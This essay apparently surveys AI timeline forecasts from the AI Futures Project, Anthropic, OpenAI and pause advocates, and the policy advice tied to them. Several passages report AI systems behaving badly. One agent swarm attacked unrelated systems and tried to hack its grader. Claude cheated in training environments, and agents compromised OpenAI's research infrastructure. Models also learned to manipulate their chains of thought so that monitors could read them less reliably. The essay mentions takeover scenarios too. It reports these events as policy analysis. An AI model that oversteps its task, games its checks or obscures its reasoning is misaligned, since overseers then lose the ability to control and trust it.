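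The scenario's clearest error was its prediction that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring chips. The AI Futures Project saw no sign of either. The scenario also described the leading company as secure enough to keep out major criminal groups, a level its authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached. Among other things, it correctly predicted that training AIs to code would also make them good hackers. FutureSearch compared this prediction with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws in April 2026. Anthropic's testers attributed that skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

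### November 2026: back to 2027

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. On November 5, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had placed five months later. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

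All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with an SAR would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The SAR is a later milestone than the AC, and in August even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

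They extended the new data in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations from their old model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. They haven't worked out why the model was so far off in August.

Much of this depends on a single estimate from one company. Eighty percent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of 1.74, which agrees with the group's 1.7. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.23. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often grant that AI may automate its own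 field but think it will then lack data for learning other kinds of work, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. This objection weakens the TED-AI forecast much more than the SAR forecast.

Others partly agreed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly toward early automation of AI research but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterward, since that depends on whether self-improvement keeps accelerating without more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

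The group's dates have moved by years in both directions within twelve months. The December 2025 delay came mostly from fixes to the model. The dates have since moved toward 2027, mostly because of evidence that AI was improving faster than the group had expected. This evidence makes the recent revisions harder to dismiss, but the forecast may well change again, given how much it changed in three months.

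### What the forecasts assume

Until August 2026, AI 2027's authors hadn't settled whether they were predicting what would actually happen or how fast progress could go without non-technical delays such as regulation. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. They then agreed that every forecast would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

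That makes them conditional forecasts, so an actual prediction also has to account for a possible slowdown. If a forecaster gives the AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, a 30% chance that a law, a treaty or the companies' own restraint will push it past that date lowers the figure to 35%. FutureSearch counted government intervention among its reasons for a later date, so part of the gap between it and the group may not be a disagreement about technology.

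### The scenario and the authors' advice

AI 2027 has a "race" ending, in which AI takes over, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humanity survives and prospers but a small group of technology executives and US officials controls the AIs. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. It chose both for plausibility, so the slowdown ending isn't a policy proposal.

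The authors gave their advice later and separately, first in Plan A and then, more urgently, with the November forecast. They wrote that if an SAR is coming in 2027, the ideal response is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They don't think companies are on track to align an SAR, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and they think China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

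On December 1, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that AI companies should pause research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and that the US government should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Under this plan, American development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

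## What did Anthropic expect by early 2027, and what did it ask for?

Anthropic's dates come from a few sentences in essays and policy papers, with little reasoning given, rather than from a published model like the AI Futures Project's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the timing of powerful AI deserved its own essay, then argued briefly from scaling laws. In three years, he wrote, AI had gone from struggling with elementary arithmetic to writing nearly all the code for some of the strongest engineers he had met. He thought that if that pace continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

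### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei defined powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, and repeated the definition in January 2026. It has six parts:

1. The AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
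2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
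6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) used a shorter version of Amodei's definition of powerful AI that left out how many copies of the AI would run and how fast. It also required the AI only to match or exceed Nobel laureates, while Amodei's definition requires it to be smarter than them. The date Anthropic gave in the submission may therefore refer to slightly weaker AI than Amodei's dates do.

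### How the date moved

| Statement | Claim about powerful AI | Time it points to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Could come early, might take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2025, web post | Expected | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| March 2025, submission | Possible from late 2026, certain under the current president | Late 2026 to January 2029 |
| January 2026 | "Decent chance" in one to two years, "very strong chance" in the next few | 2027 or soon after |
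| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

In March 2025, Anthropic made a stronger forecast in a web post than in the submission the post summarized. In the post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, it wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the summer of 2027, the post's forecast will have been wrong, but the submission's sentence won't, because it gives only an earliest date. The post also credited its forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had only called an early arrival possible.

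Anthropic's one firm prediction in the submission was that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Someone who thinks powerful AI is possible from late 2026 and nearly certain by early 2029 probably has a median estimate of 2027 or 2028, although Anthropic didn't give one.

By January 2026 Amodei was more careful. He wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out, and that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. He also thought its effects could arrive a few years after the technology, so he could expect AI to become more capable than everyone in one or two years while allowing one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

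Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw a more than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. In January, Amodei had thought this might be only one to two years away. Clark's estimate leaves up to a 40% chance that it takes longer than that, until after 2028, so Anthropic's leaders were not all expecting it in 2027.

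In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Clark and Marina Favaro extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Claude models had gone from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, and the length was doubling about every four months. Clark and Favaro expected that in 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take people days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. This matches the trend, since three more doublings would turn 12 hours into 96 by March 2027, or almost two and a half working weeks. But the extrapolation covers only the part of the definition about working alone.

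In autumn Amodei warned of nearer dangers. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. In November he wrote that AI might be capable of full recursive self-improvement "in the near future".

Anthropic's expected date for the arrival of powerful AI moved back by roughly six months to a year between March 2025 and June 2026. The statements are too vague for a more exact figure, and the June statement is conditional.

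### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic thought powerful AI was about two years away and made six requests, of which only the one for electricity included a target year. It projected that training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts by 2027, so it proposed adding 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by then. Like Aschenbrenner's cluster forecast, the five-gigawatt projection now looks high compared with the sites that Epoch AI lists.

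The other requests had no deadlines:

- **Government testing:** keep the AI Safety Institute, and give agencies the staff and classified computers to test models for national security risks.
- **Export controls:** restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, and review more of the smaller chip orders. Some countries could buy up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license.
- **Laboratory security:** share intelligence about threats with AI companies, and write security standards for the data centers that train and run models.
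- **Government adoption:** find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and give them AI to help.
- **Economic monitoring:** add questions about AI to Census Bureau surveys, and study how AI might change the tax base.

Agencies could have started on most of this without a new law. Anthropic thought mandatory testing should come later, if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks.

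Anthropic's requests were modest for a company that expected a "country of geniuses" within two years. Amodei said in June 2026 that stronger measures had not seemed possible, because officials saw the AI of the time as something like a new consumer app and nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Rules written too early might miss the worst risks and create a lot of useless work. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, under which requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. It therefore supported transparency laws in California and New York that make companies disclose their safety practices and test results. Its other main request was chip export controls, which Amodei hoped would hold back authoritarian states for a few years and let democracies build AI more carefully.

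### Binding rules, then pacing

By June 2026, Amodei considered the risks real enough to justify binding rules, citing the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which regulators test and can ground. Anthropic's proposed framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or deter dangerous releases.

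Anthropic (2026) wanted developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Because the deadline for hiring an evaluator runs from enactment, it doesn't help if Congress is slow. If the law passed in mid-2027, the evaluators might not start until the end of that year, when Amodei thought powerful AI might already exist.

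The framework also covered defenses such as disease surveillance, stockpiles of protective equipment and sturdier infrastructure. Anthropic wrote that these take years to build and that many are worth having however AI develops, so this part of its advice depends much less on the early 2027 date.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He proposed three steps:

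- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts work inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed to this at once and has since begun.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

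The November essay proposed legislation to put pacing into effect. The most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that an agency should be able to lengthen it substantially. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that he backs three bills on chip controls.

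Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It also delayed training its next model from November to January, and it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

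In 2025 Anthropic asked for more electricity, which would have sped up American AI, but in late 2026 it asked for slower progress. Its forecast arrival date can't explain the change, because that date had moved slightly later. Less time remained until that date, but Amodei attributes the change mainly to evidence of danger and to the acceleration of AI research.

### Was 2023 too early to slow down?

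In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks this made little sense because researchers had no good use for the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

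An example with invented dates shows why the timing of a pause or slowdown matters. Suppose models worth studying arrive in 2025 and dangerous ones in 2028, which gives alignment researchers three years. A one-year pause in 2023 delays both by a year, so the researchers still have three years. A one-year slowdown in 2026 delays only the dangerous models, so the researchers have four years.

Anthropic's experiments support this. In one described by Amodei, Claude cheated in its training environments after being told not to, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. Researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating there was welcome because it helped them. They would have struggled to discover this with a model too weak to cheat.

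But alignment research is only one use for extra time. In the example, either delay moves the dangerous models to 2029, so legislators and treaty negotiators gain a year in both cases. They could have used it. Anthropic wrote in June that verification systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build and that "we don't have that long" for AI. Amodei could reply that governments wouldn't have acted in 2023 because they hadn't yet seen the danger. That may be true, but then the time would have been wasted for lack of political will, even though there was useful work to do.

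The argument also doesn't explain why Amodei changed his mind during 2026. In January he was already describing models that cheated, deceived and blackmailed people in tests, so researchers had plenty to study. He still called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would carry on. A slowdown may make sense only if researchers have something useful to do with the time, but having that wasn't enough to persuade him.

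It is also unclear how the United States could gain a year or two by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year slowdown would use up that entire lead unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's steps so far would gain only weeks. Häggström thinks Amodei should stop rather than slow down, and compares him to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

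*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. A coordinated slowdown could protect its lead. This self-interest is a good reason not to let the company set the pace, but it doesn't affect whether alignment researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023.

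### Is powerful AI here yet?

By December 2026, AI meets parts of Amodei's definition. In mathematics, it has clearly proved unsolved theorems. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the most famous example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. AI also nearly meets the definition in programming. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and Anthropic judged this code roughly as good as human code and expected it to be better within the year. But the definition requires AI to be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields. A computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable test for a great novel or for judgment in biology, so people can reasonably disagree about whether AI has reached that level.

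AI can also work alone for long periods. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. AI can therefore already handle tasks that take hours and, on Anthropic's trend, will handle tasks that take days by the end of 2026. Tasks that take weeks are less certain. These figures are also for tasks that the AI completes only half the time, which is less reliable than an employee should be.

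Teams of AI agents already collaborate. In April, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

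The evidence on speed is mixed. In one case Claude took about two hours to fix a fault that would normally take an engineer two or three days. Assuming eight-hour days, Claude worked 8 to 12 times as fast, which is around the bottom of Amodei's range. A company needs enough computers to run millions of copies, and Amodei expected clusters to be large enough by about 2027. Skill with equipment is harder to judge. AI agents can operate computers, but the definition requires them to outdo the most capable people at every kind of remote work and to control physical tools. In June, Anthropic still described capable robotics as something that might follow soon after recursive self-improvement.

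In the same month, Anthropic said large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose goals. It had studied 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. These gaps have probably narrowed since then, given how much AI progress has sped up.

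Anthropic doesn't seem to think the whole definition has been met, though the clearest evidence is indirect. In November Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" but could not yet build its own successors without human involvement. Millions of tireless programmers, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and able to work alone for weeks, could almost certainly build them. The forecast in the March 2025 web post has only a few months left to come true.

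## What dates has OpenAI given?

OpenAI's leaders have given dates for superintelligence since 2023. They have always hedged these dates, and have given as little reasoning for them as Anthropic gave for its dates for powerful AI. Since October 2025, the company has also set dates for building an automated AI researcher.

### From ten years to a couple of years

OpenAI first gave a date in May 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team and gave an earlier date. Altman published the best-known forecast on a personal blog, in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), and returned to the subject in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever, gave a date during a company livestream in October 2025. The most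 recent date in the table is from a speech in New Delhi, which Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Time it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI exceeds experts in most domains | By May 2033 |
| July 2023 | Sutskever and Jan Leike | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | By 2030 |
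| September 2024 | Altman | "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" | 2030 to 2035 |
| June 2025 | Altman | "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence" | No date |
| October 2025 | Pachocki | Possibly less than a decade away | By October 2035 |
| February 2026 | Altman | "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" | Around early 2028 |

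On September 23, 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away. From that date, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 4,000 in September 2035. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, counted up to 5,000 days, which would end in mid-2038. Altman added that it might take longer, so no date could prove the forecast wrong.

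The New Delhi forecast gives a much earlier date. Two years from that speech is about 1,240 days after the blog post, so Altman's date moved at least two years earlier in the 17 months between them. Part of that shift may be because "early versions" of superintelligence could be much weaker than the finished thing. Altman also said in New Delhi that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. That claim is about quantity, so enough copies of a human-level AI would make it true.

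Other statements sound like forecasts of superintelligence but set a lower bar. Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that it would be very surprising if by 2030 no model could do things "that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). A model that proves theorems no mathematician had been able to prove arguably does that already. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but his evidence was that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explained that "takeoff" meant the moment AI begins to improve itself, and placed Altman among those who expect it to be slow. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was saying on a podcast that "we're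 now, like, in the singularity", a remark that gives no date to check.

In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. That forecast turned out too cautious, since Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis a year later.

### Setting a target instead

Someone asked during the October 2025 livestream when AGI would happen. Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Decoder reported that Pachocki's roadmap also had an earlier stage, a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026.

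This answer was sensible for a company, because managers can plan for an AI that does a particular job by a particular month but can't assign staff to "superintelligence in a few thousand days". The target has since shaped what OpenAI works on. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but had chosen not to because automated research and alignment were more urgent. The target may also have helped OpenAI raise money. Bellan (2025) noted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* that OpenAI announced the goal on the day it completed a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise capital.

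OpenAI's new dates are less useful than the old ones to a government trying to prepare. The target is for a tool that might lead to superintelligence, and OpenAI hasn't said how long it would take to get from that tool to superintelligence.

OpenAI has kept the date of March 2028 but described the automated researcher differently each time. On the livestream, Pachocki called it "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*). In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, working alongside its human researchers. By September, the goal was an automated researcher that works "under human supervision".

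These descriptions are compatible, since a junior scientist can run a large project alone and still have a supervisor. But a company could reach the June version well before the October one, and how the researcher compares with milestones like the Automated Coder depends on how much supervision it still needs. If OpenAI announces success in March 2028, the announcement won't mean much until OpenAI specifies which version it has built.

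The company's claims about AGI have the same weakness. In August 2026, Altman told TIME to expect an internal system by the end of the year that OpenAI would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On September 3, at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model, Brockman told reporters that, in his personal view, OpenAI had already reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

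### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

Three days after the Astra launch, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the intern goal on time. A research intern here means an AI that can complete "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. In May, agents still ran for fewer hours than people worked. The figure measures how long agents ran, including time spent on ideas that failed, so it is not a measure of research output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for each human day.

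Spending has the same limitation. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than before. It expected research as a whole to speed up less than these numbers rose, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

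Success rates are a better measure of ability. OpenAI had an AI classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to agents. Among the tasks whose outcomes it could establish, success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents completed 70% of such tasks, an invented figure, and 55% of those successes needed help, they would finish about 32% of the tasks without help.

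That is compatible with the definition, because an intern works under direction. It's harder to reconcile with the charter's "highly autonomous systems", although the figures predate Astra's release. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents did. People set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, written the definition, and then judged its own success. The objection is fair, but there is some evidence that the company didn't weaken the definition at the last minute. In March, Heaven (2026) had already reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the intern was supposed to handle tasks that take a person a few days. There is no outside test, and the intervention rate that OpenAI reported is for tasks of up to a day, while the more demanding part of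 its definition is tasks of several days.

### What the dates were for

In 2023 OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it started a crash program on alignment for that reason. Sutskever and Leike gave their Superalignment team four years to work out how to align superintelligence, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). If superintelligence arrived at the very end of the decade, the deadline would fall a couple of years before it.

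The plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the remaining alignment research. People can't reliably judge the work of AI much smarter than they are, so the team wanted AI to help evaluate other AI. The team also planned to automate the search for bad behavior and to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them. OpenAI listed Aschenbrenner among the contributors, a year before he published *Situational Awareness*.

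OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. The mid-2027 deadline is now about seven months away, and Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The original plan required an automated researcher early enough to solve the problem by that deadline. OpenAI still plans to build one, but its target is now March 2028, about eight months after the deadline.

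The expectation of a gentler takeoff supported a different policy, called iterative deployment. OpenAI releases each model, learns from how people use it, and lets society adapt before releasing the next. Altman expected the changes of the 2030s to be enormous but manageable for the people living through them, since people adapt to almost anything. This argument holds only if the steps between models stay small enough to learn from, whether superintelligence comes in 2028 or 2038.

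In November 2025 OpenAI came close to saying that its policy advice depended on how fast AI develops and spreads. It wrote that conventional policy should work if AI spreads like earlier technologies. If superintelligence arrives faster than anything humanity has seen, it wrote, typical regulation probably can't do much, and companies will need to work closely with the executive branches of several countries. In either case, it asked for minimal extra regulation of AI at the capability level of the time.

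OpenAI's advice on international control has changed less than its dates. In May 2023, when OpenAI thought superhuman AI was conceivable within ten years, it proposed an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also suggested that companies or governments could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Altman made the IAEA comparison again in New Delhi, when he thought superintelligence might be two years away. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organization that could make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed".

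### Can a company hold a 2028 target and call for slowing down?

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on the same day that OpenAI reported strong progress toward the automated researcher it plans to have by March 2028. In it, he expects and hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars ...". He also asks governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority, and proposes that auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce safety requirements for continued development.

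The reasons for slowing down are technical. Researchers train AI on examples and rewards, then have to hope that it will act on the right values in situations that training didn't cover. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when this works, so OpenAI has relied on reading its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting. This is becoming less reliable because the models have got better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

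Yet Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also had a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he gave reasons for the company to keep working toward it. OpenAI believes it can stay at the frontier only by doing so. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was defense, because he thought only powerful, aligned AI could protect computer systems from other AI. Kahn found this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI, and thought OpenAI hadn't entirely resolved the conflict between this work and Pachocki's wish to slow down.

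OpenAI's Pachocki wants both to steer automated research toward alignment and monitoring and to coordinate a slowdown wherever safety falls behind. Progress on safety has often come from progress on capability. For example, OpenAI could monitor chains of thought only after it had built models that reason in words. On this view, the extra time from a slowdown is partly for automated safety research, so a slowdown would achieve less if work on the automated researcher stopped.

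OpenAI can consistently hold both a date and a safety condition as long as the date gives way when the two conflict. OpenAI says it would, since whether to proceed "must depend on our ability to preserve human control". Altman told Axios (2026) that progress in alignment and safety would probably set the company's pace from now on. Neither statement specifies what result would make OpenAI postpone its March 2028 date, so outsiders can't tell how firm the condition is.

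The argument is weaker on whether an automated researcher would help safety more than capability. Pachocki observes that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure. Tests can measure how well a model codes, but it is hard to measure whether it would behave honestly in a situation nobody foresaw. An AI researcher trained this way may well speed up capability work more than safety work, and OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace.

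OpenAI has already slowed down once. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It still announced the intern goal on schedule in September.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a narrow restriction may achieve little. On August 7 the company confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model could be a critical cybersecurity risk. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly found other uses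 for the chips. OpenAI concluded that discussions of the pace of AI should also cover where restricted computing power goes.

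## What do A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human assume?

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both call for governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. They put this condition ahead of any date, whereas OpenAI has a date for its automated researcher and a safety condition that might postpone it. Both papers still give dates, because a government that thinks it has decades won't pass emergency laws this year.

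### Three to fifteen years

In October 2024, Miotti's group estimated that AGI or superintelligence would arrive in 3 to 15 years, or between late 2027 and late 2039. Miotti explained the range in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He took the early end from estimates by people in the field, of which he named only Altman's. The late end allows for scaling to slow down or stop working, in which case better algorithms and other advances would still bring gains, but more slowly.

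Miotti read Altman's "few thousand days" as roughly three years or a little more, but the phrase implied 2030 at the earliest. Starting the range at 2027 wasn't unreasonable, since Aschenbrenner had already argued for AGI by then, but it needed a source other than Altman.

Readers of the online post announcing *A Narrow Path* also complained about its sources. One checked the introduction claim by claim and couldn't tell which "reasonable" estimates the group was relying on. This reader added that companies might be willing to spend $100 billion on AGI and still not get enough computing power for it. Another reader checked the two documents the group cited for its claim that AI companies treat superintelligence as a matter of "when", and found them full of hedges like "could arrive".

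Miotti responded to doubts about timing by arguing that the exact date doesn't matter much, because governments are so slow that they would struggle to meet even a deadline of five to ten years. He thought the world would be in real trouble whether it had three years or fifteen, unless it started planning now. This is a good answer to someone who thinks his range is off by five years, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 could still reasonably ask for more research before any treaty.

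### How the plan gets to twenty years

In A Narrow Path, the 20-year ban on superintelligence is Phase 0. In Phase 1, governments would set up an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA and a joint laboratory called GUARD to keep rival countries from undermining the ban. The laboratory would do research too dangerous for private companies. It would share results it had shown to be safe with member countries, giving countries a reason to join. In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to predict an AI's abilities before anyone builds it. Miotti compares the field today to the study of temperature before anyone could measure it. Developers would then use this science to build powerful AI that people can control, but not superintelligence.

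Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20 years are "a forcing function". Policy proposals are often vague, and setting a number makes the people writing them check whether the measures would stop superintelligence for that long. He also thought that building the institutions and the science could take about 20 years, allowing for the usual delays, though some people he knew thought even that was too short. The number is therefore based on an estimate of how long governments and scientists need, so it would be the same whether superintelligence was due in 2028 or 2038.

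A Narrow Path proposes limiting both the computing power of each data center and the size of each training run. A country that broke the rules would then need years to train a forbidden model, a delay that nuclear inspectors call breakout time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest legal data center performs 10¹⁹ operations a second and the forbidden model needs 10²⁷. Inspectors would have 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to notice the training. If the country smuggled in enough chips to double the data center's power, training would still take about 19 months.

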